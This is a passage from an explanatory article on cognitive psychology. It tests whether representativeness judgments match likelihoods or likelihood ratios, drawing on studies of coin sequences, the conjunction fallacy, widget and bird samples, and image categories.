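| Above 55%, up to 65% | 20.5% | 13.5% | 0.07% |
| Above 65% | 17.2% | 0.09% | Almost 0 |

In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman described the same result for height. People gave the same probability that the average height of a group of men would be more than six feet, whether the group had 10, 100 or 1,000 members. If men's heights average 5 feet 10 inches with a standard deviation of 3 inches, the probability is about 1.7% for 10 men and less than one in 10 billion for 100.

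Part of the 1972 result may come from how the question divides up the outcomes. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found that people spread their estimates too evenly over the categories they are shown. When there are many categories and most are improbable, this alone would inflate the estimates for extreme outcomes. In the first of two experiments, they asked 104 customers at a Pittsburgh food court for the probability of exactly 5 heads in 10 tosses, which is 24.6%. The average estimate was 20% when people had to estimate all 11 possible numbers of heads, and 39% when they only had to divide the probability between 5 heads and any other number. After accounting for these effects, Benjamin and colleagues concluded that people's beliefs about ten tosses were reasonably accurate.

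Beliefs about 1,000 tosses were inaccurate, even though the experimenters made the task easy to get roughly right. They chose five ranges with nearly equal probabilities, so participants could have spread their estimates evenly and been close to correct.

| Heads in 1,000 tosses | True probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–487 | 21.5% | 26% |
| 488–496 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 497–503 | 18% | 21% |
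| 504–512 | 20% | 13.5% |
| 513–1,000 | 21.5% | 27% |

People overestimated both ends, so they expected large samples to vary more than they do. They also overestimated the middle range, as if samples were especially likely to match the coin's odds almost exactly. A likelihood would give the second column of the table. The errors are much smaller than those from 1972, but they appeared even though participants had a weak financial incentive to be accurate.

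People are not completely indifferent to sample size either. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first version of the law of large numbers, thought that "even the stupidest man" knew it by instinct. In *The role of sample size in sample evaluation*, Bar-Hillel showed that people can be brought to judge larger samples as more accurate, but that they seem to respond more to the proportion of the population sampled than to the number of cases. This can lead them to favor the less accurate sample. A sample of 100 from a town of 1,000 people covers 10% of the town, while a sample of 1,000 from a city of a million covers only 0.1%. If half of the people in each place hold an opinion, the standard error is about 4.7 percentage points in the town and 1.6 in the city, so the city's sample is far more accurate.

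The quiz in *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?* gave similarly mixed results. On questions closely modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's, people tended to answer that sample size made no difference. On some other questions they preferred to gather more data, even when there was already enough. Two questions differed only in whether the sample was too small or adequate, and people asked for more data equally often in both. They evidently knew that sample size could matter but could not tell how large a sample was enough.

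Trained researchers make a related mistake. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked the psychologists in their 1969 survey to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a result 2.23 standard errors from zero. The psychologists then estimated the probability that a further group of 10 would give a significant result by a one-tailed test. If the true effect is the one the first group showed, the expected result in a group half the size is 2.23/√2, or 1.58 standard errors, just short of the 1.645 needed for significance, so the probability is about 0.47. This number, the power of the test, is a likelihood because it is the probability of a significant result given an effect of a certain size. The median answer was 0.85, and only 9 of 84 respondents answered between 0.40 and 0.60.

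### Coin tosses and birth orders

A fair coin produces any exact sequence of six tosses with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Summarising the 1972 findings a year later, Tversky and Kahneman reported that people thought one of three such sequences more probable than the others. If representativeness were likelihood, all these sequences would be equally representative of the coin and people would judge them equally probable. Kahneman and Tversky also found unequal judgments for the order of births in a family. With B for a boy and G for a girl, people judged the order BGBBBB less probable than GBGBBG, and BBBGGG less probable than GBBGBG.

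A defender of the likelihood definition could argue that people may be judging the probability of a family *like* the one described, rather than the probability of its exact birth order. Of the 64 possible orders, 20 have three boys and three girls and only 6 have five boys and one girl, which accounts for the first comparison. The second comparison is harder to explain because both families have three of each. The defender would have to suppose that people also notice how often the sex changes from one birth to the next. Only 2 of the 20 orders keep all the boys together and all the girls together, while 4 have the same number of changes as GBBGBG.

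This addition puts the likelihoods in the right order, but the explanation now depends mostly on which class is chosen. A person could place BBBGGG in the class of orders with equal numbers of Bs and Gs or in the class of orders with a single change, and the formula P(d|h) does not specify which. Gigerenzer's complaint about choosing features after seeing people's answers therefore applies to classes too.

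Beliefs about what comes next are harder to explain with a likelihood. In the gambler's fallacy, people think tails is more probable after a run of heads. Tversky and Kahneman traced this to a belief that chance corrects itself, and gave an example with IQ scores. The average IQ of the children in a city is 100, and the first child in a random sample of 50 has an IQ of 150. Many people still expect the sample to average 100, which would require the other 49 children to average slightly below 100. The correct expectation is (150 + 49 × 100)/50, or 101, because the later scores dilute the effect of the first but are not expected to cancel it.

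In the experiments by Benjamin and colleagues, people on average gave the first toss a 44% to 50% chance of heads, but gave a toss that followed nine heads only a 32% to 37% chance. Fewer than half the participants seemed to hold the gambler's fallacy, though it was much more common than the opposite belief. When people bet on which of two exact sequences had occurred more often, the results were in the same direction but not statistically significant, so the evidence that people misjudge exact sequences is weaker when money is at stake.

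The same participants also gave inconsistent answers. They thought that after nine heads, another head was about half as frequent as a tail, which makes nine heads followed by a tail twice as frequent as ten heads. The tail can fall in any of ten places, so if each of the ten orders is at least as frequent as nine heads followed by a tail, nine heads out of ten must be at least 20 times as frequent as ten out of ten. But when participants estimated the frequencies of these totals directly, they judged nine heads to be only about 10 times as frequent as ten, which is correct. They therefore cannot have based both answers on one set of likelihoods, even a mistaken one. The likelihood definition would need to explain why people seem to use accurate likelihoods for totals but not for the next toss.

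### Compound outcomes

In the Linda problem, the conjunction is the hypothesis, and likelihoods can rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" because they are shares of different groups. This is impossible when the conjunction is the outcome. For any events A and B and any hypothesis h,

P(B|h) = P(A and B|h) + P(not A and B|h)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A and B|h) cannot be greater than P(B|h). The two are equal only if B never happens without A. Raising both likelihoods to a power, or dividing them by a common total, does not change their order. Giving some weight to the base rate does not change it either, since *h* is the same on both sides.

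Tversky and Kahneman tested this case in 1983 with a die that has four green faces and two red ones. The experimenter rolls it 20 times and records the colours. People choose one of three sequences and win $25 if it appears anywhere in the record. The sequence RGRRR is GRGRRR without its first letter, so whenever GRGRRR appears, RGRRR appears too.

| Sequence | Probability of appearing in 20 rolls | Usual rank for representativeness | Share who bet on it for real money |
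|---|---|---|---|
| RGRRR | 12.5% | 2 | 33% |
| GRGRRR | 8.1% | 1 | 65% |
| GRRRRR | 4.1% | 3 | 2% |

Of 50 people who ranked the sequences by how representative they were of the die, 88% put GRGRRR first and GRRRRR last. Of the 125 students who played for money, 65% bet on GRGRRR, as did 62% of the other 135, who only imagined the bet. Choosing it over RGRRR reduced the expected winnings from about $3.12 to $2.02. The likelihoods predict a preference for RGRRR. People seem to have compared the proportions of green, which are one in five for RGRRR and two in six for GRGRRR, with the expected four in six.

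Putting the extra green at the end made no difference. Of 59 people, 63% preferred RGRRRG to RGRRR, even though its first five letters are RGRRR. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students an argument for each answer, 76% chose the valid argument. Most people could recognise the rule here, though few noticed by themselves that it applied.

People made the same error in a problem about tennis, which involved no game of chance. In October 1980, soon after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people ranked four possible outcomes of the 1981 final from most to least probable, assuming that he would reach it. They gave "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" an average rank of 2.2 and "Borg will lose the first set" a rank of 2.7, and 72% of them broke the conjunction rule. Another 56 people checked lists of imaginary set results against the four outcomes. Almost all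 of them read "lose the first set" as including matches that Borg went on to win, so ambiguous wording does not explain the result.

Tversky and Kahneman used the tennis problem to argue against the idea that people report the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. They wrote that, whatever its merits for Linda, this account makes no sense for Borg, because people would have to judge the probability that he reaches the final given how the final ends. That probability is 1 for every outcome, since a player must reach the final to play in it, so it cannot favour one outcome over another.

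This argument is incomplete because the evidence people had about Borg was his strength as a player, not his place in the final. They could have compared the probability that a finalist is as strong as Borg given that he loses the first set but wins the match with the probability given only that he loses the first set. The first is higher, since strong players recover more often. Borg's strength then has the same role as Linda's description, and the likelihood reproduces the error. But this version treats the result of the match as the hypothesis and the player's strength as the data. In the hospital problem, the natural assignment is the reverse, with the known birth rate as the hypothesis. A defender of the likelihood definition needs a rule for deciding which is the hypothesis and which is the data before seeing people's answers.

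### Ratings of representativeness

The ratings compare representativeness with likelihood more directly. In the same 1983 paper, 105 Stanford students judged whether it was more representative of a Hollywood actress to be divorced more than four times or to vote Democratic, and 65% chose the divorces. Of another 102 students, 83% thought that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than have been divorced more than four times. The second question measures the students' own estimates of P(d|h), so the result does not depend on whether their beliefs about actresses are accurate.

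Tversky and Kahneman asked the same groups about the weights of female students at Stanford. In the first group, 68% thought it more representative to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135. In the second group, 78% thought more women were in the heavier range. Since different people answered the two questions, no one person's answers contradicted the likelihood definition. But if the groups were alike, at least 48% of people would give both conflicting answers about actresses (65 + 83 − 100), and at least 46% would do so about weight.

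The two cases have different explanations. Being divorced more than four times is diagnostic of Hollywood actresses, because people believe it is much more common among them than among other women. A ratio of likelihoods can capture this, but a single likelihood cannot. In the weight example, the typical range is very narrow. Tversky and Kahneman had made this point in 1981 with the weight of a middle-aged man. A weight of 197.25 pounds is more representative than a weight under 135 pounds, but much less probable. If such men average 190 pounds with a standard deviation of 25, about 1.4% weigh less than 135, while only about 0.4% are within an eighth of a pound of 197.25.

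Replacing the probability of a range with its density, the probability per pound, can fix the weight examples. A narrow range near the average has a higher density than a wide one in the tail. The change is reasonable, since statisticians use densities as likelihoods when a measurement can take any value. But it does not help with the actresses, because votes and divorces have no common scale for measuring density.

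A likelihood does not reproduce judgments about playing cards either. Tversky and Kahneman compared two random samples of four cards, one made up of the four of clubs, nine of diamonds, ace of spades and king of hearts, and the other of any four cards from the same suit. The first seems more representative of the pack. But it is only one of 270,725 possible samples, while 2,860 samples (715 for each suit), or about 1.1% of the total, consist of a single suit. The less representative outcome is therefore 2,860 times as probable. As with the birth orders, people may see the first sample as an instance of a class, such as "one card from each suit". That class has 28,561 members and is about ten times as probable as a single suit.

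Nested categories cause a further difficulty. Tversky and Kahneman observed that a chicken is a worse example of a bird than of an animal, and that rice is an unrepresentative vegetable but a representative food. Every bird is an animal, and there are fewer birds than animals, so chickens must be a larger share of birds than of animals, which makes P(chicken|bird) greater than P(chicken|animal). On the likelihood definition, an instance is therefore always more representative of the narrower category, contrary to these judgments.

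### Widgets and birds

A sample can also be too typical to be representative. Tenenbaum and Griffiths showed 138 Stanford undergraduates drawings of 30 "widgets" from a factory, which looked like nuts or bolts and varied only in size, following a normal distribution. The students then rated how representative each of three samples was of the factory's widgets, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each sample had one widget of average size, one larger and one smaller, and the samples differed in how far the other two were from the average.

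For independent draws, the likelihood of a sample is the product of the densities of its members. If the outer widgets are z standard deviations from the average, this product is proportional to e^(−z²), which is highest when all three are close to average.

| Sample | Distance of outer widgets from average | Likelihood relative to the narrow sample | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.05 standard deviations | 1 | 5.2 |
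| Intermediate | 1 standard deviation | 0.37 | 7.1 |
| Broad | 2.85 standard deviations | 0.0003 | 6.9 |

The students rated the intermediate sample significantly higher than the narrow one, although the narrow sample is about 2.7 times as likely. The broad sample is stronger evidence against the definition, though Tenenbaum and Griffiths emphasised the first comparison. It is about 3,400 times less likely than the narrow sample, yet the students rated it nearly as high as the intermediate one. They wanted the sample to show the range of sizes as well as the average. Tversky and Kahneman's hundred identical average men fail to represent a population for the same reason.

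In the second experiment, another 135 students rated sets of bird pictures for how well they represented birds in general. Three robins received 5.1, a robin with an ostrich and a penguin 5.3, and a robin with an eagle and a seagull 6.3, which was significantly higher than both of the others. A separate group of 100 people had rated the robin more representative than any of the other birds.

On the likelihood definition, these ratings of single birds imply that P(robin|bird) is higher than the corresponding probability for an eagle or a seagull. Three robins in a row are then more probable than a robin, an eagle and a seagull in that order, which conflicts with the students' ratings of the samples. This argument does not depend on actual bird counts. The conflict can disappear if order does not matter, because three different birds can appear in six orders and three robins in only one. The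 mixed sample is then more probable unless robins are more than about 2.4 times as common as the other two (taking their geometric mean). Ignoring order does not resolve the conflict for the widgets, because the three sizes in every sample are different and the factor of six applies to all of them.

Likelihood also falls as a sample gets longer. Each additional toss of a fair coin halves the probability of an exact sequence. Tenenbaum and Griffiths pointed out that any sequence is therefore less likely than a shorter sequence it contains, yet may easily be more representative. Two heads have a likelihood of 1/4 and a well-mixed sequence of eight tosses has a likelihood of 1/256, but few people would call the two heads the better example of a fair coin.

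### Numerical predictions

The findings about coins, dice and ratings concern outcomes or samples. In numerical prediction, people instead estimate an unknown quantity from evidence, such as a student's future grades from a test score. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1973 that such predictions are "not properly regressive" and almost unaffected by how reliable the evidence is.

Regression here means moving a prediction towards the average. Suppose scores and grades are both normally distributed, each is measured in standard deviations from its average, and their correlation is r. The best prediction for a student with a score of x is r × x. If the correlation is 0.3, the best prediction for a student who scores 1.5 standard deviations above average is a grade only 0.45 standard deviations above average. If the test is useless, r is 0 and the best prediction for every student is the average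 grade. Someone who predicts by matching the grade to the score will predict 1.5 for the first student whatever the correlation.

To see what a likelihood would produce, let the grade y be the hypothesis and the score x the data. Among students with grade y, scores average r × y. The likelihood of a score x is therefore highest for the grade at which r × y equals x, which is

y = x/r

Since r is less than 1, this prediction is more extreme than the score, and it becomes more extreme as the test gets worse.

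| Correlation between score and grade | Correct prediction | Matching the score | Grade with the highest likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

A person who chose the grade with the highest likelihood would predict a grade 5 standard deviations above average for a student whose score was good but not remarkable. This prediction is absurd, because only about one in 3.5 million students would get a grade that high. The normalised likelihood peaks at the same grade, so it leads to the same prediction.

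Giving some weight to the base rate brings the prediction back towards the average. With weights a on the likelihood and b on the base rate, the peak falls exactly at the student's score when b/a equals r/(1 + r), which is 0.375 for a correlation of 0.6 and 0.23 for a correlation of 0.3. To keep matching the score, a person would have to give the base rate less relative weight when the evidence was *less* reliable. This is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people ignore reliability. The verbal account needs no such adjustment, because a good score resembles good grades to the same degree however reliable the test is.

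Tversky and Kahneman gave a job interview as an example of the same problem. A candidate makes an excellent impression, and success in a very difficult job fits that impression well. But interviews are poor predictors of success, and few people succeed in such jobs, so the candidate may still be unlikely to succeed.

*On the study of statistical intuitions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982) distinguishes two ways of explaining an error of judgment. A positive analysis identifies the heuristic that produces the wrong answer, and a negative analysis explains why people do not find the correct rule. The paper uses non-regressive prediction as an example for negative analysis. A likelihood that fitted people's judgments would supply only the positive analysis.

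### Causes and effects

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that an outcome can be representative of a model because the model has "a propensity to produce the outcome". That propensity sounds very much like the likelihood, P(d|h). For example, a policy is in character for a president if such a president would probably adopt it, whether or not it resembles him.

The formula does not supply a value for the likelihood. One can calculate the likelihood of 10 boys in 15 births because the binomial distribution follows from the description of the problem, but nobody has a distribution of policies for one president. To obtain a likelihood, one must specify a group of similar presidents or a theory of this president's motives, and that choice would contain most of the psychological content. Conditional probability also does not distinguish a cause from a mere sign. P(fever|pneumonia) may be the same number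 whether people believe pneumonia produces the fever or only that the two often occur together.

Where the formula does make a prediction about causes, it is often wrong. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the probability of events in 1983. Half judged a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate (geometric mean) was 2.2%. The others judged an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The average estimate was 0.14% among those who judged a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and 0.47% among those who judged a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations.

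Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how probable an effect is given its cause than to judge how probable the two are together. They proposed that the first, higher figure then serves as an anchor that raises the estimate for the combination. Results from another problem support this idea. The researchers told 115 students that a health survey had selected a Mr. F. at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the second option. When the second option instead combined Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr. G., 29% of another 90 people made the error.

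Some invented figures show what may have happened. Suppose that 10% of the men have had a heart attack, 30% are over 55, and 7% fall into both groups.

| Quantity | Age and heart attack of the same man | Age of a different man |
|---|---|---|
| P(heart attack) | 10% | 10% |
| P(over 55 and heart attack) | 7% | 3% |
| P(heart attack given over 55) | 23% | 10% |

People who reported the second row would not commit the fallacy in either version. People who reported the third row would commit it when both facts concern Mr. F., but would see no difference between the options when the facts concern two unrelated men.

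The third row is a likelihood, with age as the hypothesis and the heart attack as the data. So a likelihood can produce errors about causes, as it can with Borg, if one is free to choose which event to condition on. In the Mr. F. problem, that choice makes one part of the outcome the hypothesis for the other part, which the definition R(d,h) = P(d|h) neither requires nor rules out.

### Limiting the definition to hypotheses

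Most of these results fall outside Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 proposal, which concerned people who answer a question about P(h|d) with P(d|h). The hospital problem has no hypothesis to judge, and someone who rates widgets is not answering a question about probability. A defender of the proposal can therefore accept that people misjudge samples and outcomes, and say that the likelihood was meant only to explain how they judge hypotheses from evidence.

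This is a fair reading of the proposal, but it leaves much unexplained. The restriction excludes exactly the judgments that Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 definition covered. It also requires different explanations for the Linda problem and the die problem, though in both, people judge a more detailed description more probable and other people rank the same description as more representative. There may well be two processes, and Juslin and colleagues had already argued that conjunction errors occur without any stereotype to match. But a defender of the proposal then has to say when each process operates.

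Gigerenzer and Hoffrage restricted their definition to cases in which the likelihood can be interpreted as a degree of similarity. People's judgments of actresses and widgets show that likelihood and representativeness can produce opposite rankings, so a problem that contains a stereotype does not necessarily meet this condition. Researchers need to check each problem by collecting ratings of representativeness and estimates of P(d|h) separately.

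Numerical predictions still fall within the definition after the restriction. When people predict a student's grades from a test score, they are judging a hypothesis from data, which is the kind of judgment the likelihood was supposed to explain. Kahneman and Tversky had presented the failure to regress toward the mean as one of the main examples of prediction by representativeness. This counts against the defence that people do not use the heuristic for quantities on a scale, or that they do not choose the value with the highest likelihood.

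## Representativeness defined as a likelihood ratio

Judgments such as the one about divorced actresses call for a measure that compares the likelihood under one hypothesis with the likelihood under its alternatives. Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed such a measure in 2001 for one sense of "representative", being a good example of a category or process. They took a good example to be one that provides strong evidence for that category or process.

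Their measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

R(d,h) = log [P(d|h) / P(d|not h)]

In the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus R(d,h), so R(d,h) is the amount by which the data change the log odds of the hypothesis. The neighbour's description moved the odds that Steve is a librarian from 1:20 to 1:4, a factor of 5, so R is log 5, or 1.61 in natural logarithms. A value of 0 means the data leave the odds unchanged, and a negative value means the data lower them. The statistician I. J. Good and others had already recommended this quantity for measuring the weight of evidence, because it separates what the data contribute from what a person believed beforehand.

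When there are several alternatives, P(d|not h) is the average of their likelihoods, weighted by their priors:

P(d|not h) = Σ P(d|hⱼ) × P(hⱼ) / (1 − P(h))

The sum covers every hypothesis except h, and dividing by 1 − P(h) makes the weights add up to 1. The prior of h does not affect R as long as the alternatives keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Those relative probabilities do affect R, so the formula omits only the base rate of h.

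### Five tosses of a coin

Tenenbaum and Griffiths illustrated the formula with two sequences, HHHHH and HHTHT, and three coins that might have produced them. One coin is fair, one has two heads, and one is weighted to land heads three times in five.

| | Prior | HHHHH | HHTHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, fair coin | 0.90 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Likelihood, two-headed coin | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Likelihood, weighted coin | 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
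| Average likelihood, two unfair coins | | 0.539 | 0.017 |
| R for the fair coin | | −2.85 | 0.59 |

The two unfair coins have equal priors, so each gets half the weight in the average. A fair coin is equally likely to produce either sequence, but the unfair coins are much more likely to produce five heads. Five heads is therefore evidence against the fair coin, and the mixed sequence is weak evidence for it.

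HHTHT scores higher than HHHHH whatever the priors on the three coins, because both unfair coins produce HHHHH more often. The result does depend on which coins are in the set. If the only alternative is a coin that lands heads one time in five, R is 4.58 for HHHHH and 1.81 for HHTHT, so someone who suspects a bias towards tails should find HHHHH the better example of a fair coin.

### Samples from a normal distribution

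The same definition can score a whole sample, such as the widgets that Tenenbaum and Griffiths showed their students. Suppose the population is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and the sample has N members with mean m. Let S be the sum of their squared distances from m. Tenenbaum and Griffiths took every other normal distribution as an alternative, with a standard prior meant to express ignorance about its mean and spread. Apart from a constant factor and terms that are the same for every sample of that size, the result is

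R = N log S − [N(m − μ)² + S] / σ²

The term (m − μ)² lowers the score of a sample whose average differs from the population's. The term −S/σ² comes from the likelihood and lowers the score as the sample's spread, S, increases. The term N log S comes from the alternative distributions and raises the score as S increases, because a tightly clustered sample fits some narrower distribution extremely well and is therefore poor evidence for the wider population.

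The score is highest when m equals μ and S/N equals σ², that is, when the sample has the same mean and variance as the population. For the narrow, intermediate and broad samples of widgets, the formula gives −15.9, 0.1 and −7.9. The students ranked the samples in the same order, but they rated the broad sample much closer to the intermediate one than these scores suggest.

### Tests with coins and mammals

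Tenenbaum and Griffiths then compared the ratio with likelihood and similarity on two sets of judgments. In the first, 278 Stanford undergraduates imagined they were helping a casino debug its gambling machines. They rated how representative each of four sequences was of four processes: a fair coin, one that always alternates, one that mostly comes up heads and one that always comes up heads.

To calculate likelihoods, Tenenbaum and Griffiths took "mostly" to mean a probability of 0.85 and "always" to mean 0.99. They gave the four processes equal priors and assumed that the students considered no others. The table applies these assumptions to two of the processes, with the added assumption that the alternating coin is equally likely to start with heads or tails.

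| Sequence | Likelihood, fair coin | R, fair coin | Likelihood, mostly heads | R, mostly heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHTHTTTH | 0.0039 | 3.8 | 0.0003 | −1.6 |
| HTHTHTHT | 0.0039 | −3.7 | 0.0003 | −6.4 |
| HHTHTHHH | 0.0039 | 0.3 | 0.0085 | 1.9 |
| HHHHHHHH | 0.0039 | −4.6 | 0.27 | −0.1 |

For the fair coin, every sequence has the same likelihood, but the ratios vary widely. For the coin that mostly comes up heads, the best example depends on which measure is used. Eight heads are about 32 times as likely as HHTHTHHH, but they are even better evidence for the coin that always comes up heads, so their ratio is lower.

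The similarity model counted the heads and the alternations in each sequence and compared them with the averages for each process. The second set of judgments came from a 1990 study by Osherson, Smith and colleagues, in which people rated the strength of 45 arguments about mammals. For example, the premise might be that horses, chimps and seals have some unspecified biological property, and the conclusion that all mammals have it. Tenenbaum and Griffiths used each argument's strength as a stand-in for how representative the three animals in it are of mammals.

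| Model | Correlation, coins | Correlation, mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood | 0.87 | −0.31 |
| Best similarity model | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The coin results favour the ratio only slightly over similarity, and they rest on just 16 average ratings. The similarity model had three fitted parameters and the other two models had one each, which counts in favour of the ratio. But the similarity model also divided a sequence's similarity to one process by its total similarity to all four, so it too compared the alternatives. The close result may mean that comparing the alternatives matters more than whether people do so by likelihood or by similarity.

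The coin test also cannot show whether people rated evidence or probability. With four equally probable processes, the prior odds of each are 1 to 3, so R is the log posterior odds plus log 3. R therefore ranks the sequences in the same order as the posterior, which equals the normalised likelihood when the priors are equal. An experimenter would have to give the processes unequal priors to separate the measures.

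The mammal judgments are much clearer evidence against likelihood, which has a weak negative correlation with them. Horses, cows and rhinos are all close to the average mammal, so as a sample they have a high likelihood, but people thought they gave weak support for a conclusion about all mammals. The best similarity model avoids this problem. For each of the ten mammals, it finds the most similar animal in the sample, then it adds up these similarities, so a varied sample scores well. A model that added up *all* the similarities did about as badly as likelihood, with a correlation of −0.26.

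The difference between the ratio and the best similarity model was not statistically significant. The two were also not independent, because Tenenbaum and Griffiths used people's similarity judgments to place the mammals in the two-dimensional space where they calculated the ratio. Using argument strength as a stand-in for representativeness also favors this definition, because argument strength measures how well examples support a conclusion, while people may call a sample representative for other reasons.

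Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggested that similarity may describe the mental mechanism, while the likelihood ratio explains why the mechanism works as it does. For instance, the ratio would explain why people attend to alternations when they judge coin tosses. Tenenbaum and Griffiths did not conclude that people calculate the ratio, and their account makes the two definitions compatible.

### Images of a coast

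Abbott, Heller and colleagues (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Measure of Representativeness Using a Large Image Database*, tested the ratio on photographs. They had no formula for a category such as "coast", only a set of pictures with that label, so they replaced the hypothesis with the set. When there are many possible sets, the measure is approximately

R(image, set) ≈ log [P(image|set) / P(image)]

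The numerator is the probability of an image with these features given the other images in the set, and the denominator is its probability among images in general. Suppose 60% of coast pictures and 40% of all pictures have a blue upper half, while 30% of coast pictures and 3% of all pictures have a certain sandy texture. The texture is far more diagnostic of coast pictures, with a ratio of 10 compared with 1.5 for the blue, even though fewer coast pictures have it.

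Abbott and colleagues described each image by 240 measures of texture and colour. They asked 500 people, ten for each of 50 categories, to rate from 1 to 7 how good an example of the category each image was. These people rated the 1,809 images that ranked among the ten best or ten worst in a category under the ratio, the likelihood or a prototype model. A prototype model compares each image with a single summary of the category's most common features. Abbott and colleagues also tested an exemplar model, which compares each image with every other image in the category.

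| Model | Mean rating, ten best | Mean rating, ten worst | Average correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 5.23 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Likelihood | 4.89 | 4.17 | 0.22 |
| Exemplar | Not used | Not used | 0.21 |
| Prototype | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.16 |

This is a fairer test of the ratio against likelihood than the coin experiment, because the two models used the same features and differed only in whether they divided by P(image). Dividing raised the correlation with people's ratings from 0.22 to 0.35, which still leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Abbott and colleagues attributed part of this to poor labels in the database, but people presumably also look for cliffs and waves, which texture and colour capture only roughly.

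Abbott and colleagues also added a stray image from one category to each of the others and checked how far down each model ranked it. On average, the ratio placed it 81% of the way down, the likelihood 78%, and the prototype and exemplar models 73%. But they had used the ratio to select the stray images, which may have given the ratio an advantage.

### Judging whether a sequence is random

Griffiths and Tenenbaum later applied the same idea to judgments of randomness. On their account, a sequence seems random to the extent that a fair coin is more likely to have produced it than a more regular process:

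randomness = log [P(sequence|fair coin) / P(sequence|regular process)]

For sequences of a given length, the numerator is the same, so every difference in apparent randomness comes from the denominator. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) describes the denominator as the more problematic likelihood, because nobody has specified the regular process. The denominator could be based on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a sequence. HTHTHTHT is less complex than HTHHTHTT, so it makes sense to regard it as better evidence of a regular process.

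A modeller can change which sequences should seem most random by changing only the priors of the alternatives. Suppose the alternatives to a fair coin are two regular processes, one that repeats the previous outcome 90% of the time and one that switches 90% of the time. If the two are equally probable, the sequences that seem most random are those that switch about half the time, as a fair coin does on average. If the repeating process is nine times as probable as the switching one, sequences of eight tosses seem most random when they switch in four of the seven places, or 57% of the time.

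People favour sequences that switch too often as random. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found this again in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, where 359 people made 23,104 choices about which of two sequences looked more random. An AI system designed the experiments and wrote new models to explain the choices, starting from four existing ones. These included Griffiths and Tenenbaum's ratio and a model inspired by Kahneman and Tversky that compares a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness.

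The best new model predicted people's choices much better than any of the four. It compares how often a sequence switches between heads and tails with each person's ideal rate, and lowers the score for unequal numbers of the two and for long streaks. Prystawski and colleagues trace the ideal rate to Kahneman and Tversky, and some of the penalties to Griffiths and Tenenbaum, since streaks are signs of a regular process. But the model has 17 parameters for the whole group and 6 more for each person, while none of the original four had more than 7 in total. Part of the improvement came from allowing people to differ, for example in how strongly they react to a long streak, which a single ratio with one set of alternatives for everybody cannot do.

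### The conjunction fallacy as a judgment of evidence

The ratio also underlies an explanation of the conjunction fallacy. Philosophers call the effect of evidence on the credibility of a hypothesis "confirmation", as Crupi and Tentori explain in *Confirmation Theory*. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes it more probable and disconfirms it if it makes it less probable. The log likelihood ratio is one of several measures of how strongly evidence confirms or disconfirms a hypothesis.

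Of the 1,000 bank tellers in the earlier example, 100 are active feminists. Linda's description fits 38 of the tellers, including 20 of the feminists. Suppose they live in a city of 100,000 women, 5,000 of whom fit the description.

| | Bank teller | Feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the description | 1% | 0.1% |
| Probability after the description | 0.76% | 0.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.76 | 4.0 |

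The description makes it less probable that Linda is a bank teller but four times as probable that she is a feminist bank teller. "Bank teller" is still the more probable of the two, but someone who judges by the change in probability will choose "feminist bank teller".

This can happen because confirmation does not follow the conjunction rule. With T for bank teller, F for feminist and d for the description,

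P(T and F|d) / P(T and F) = [P(T|d) / P(T)] × [P(F|T and d) / P(F|T)]

The first factor on the right is the proportional change for "bank teller" alone. The second is greater than 1 whenever the description makes feminism more probable among bank tellers, in which case the conjunction gains more, or loses less, than "bank teller" does. Mackenzie (2025), in *Subjective inference*, explains that a ranking by evidence need not place an event above one of the ways it could happen, because evidence can make that way more probable even if the event itself was already certain.

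Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, proposed that people who commit the conjunction fallacy are usually assessing confirmation correctly but reporting it as a probability. They proved that their explanation does not depend on which of several measures of confirmation is used. A later review, *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?*, describes their explanation as a formal and more general version of the original representativeness account, and treats Tenenbaum and Griffiths's ratio as part of the same approach.

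*On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo, 2013) tested the proposal by separating confirmation from probability. In one experiment, people read that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Most people thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since almost everybody owns one, but they also thought the degree supported music lessons more strongly. Of the answers that broke the conjunction rule, 83% were the statement about music lessons and 17% were the one about the umbrella.

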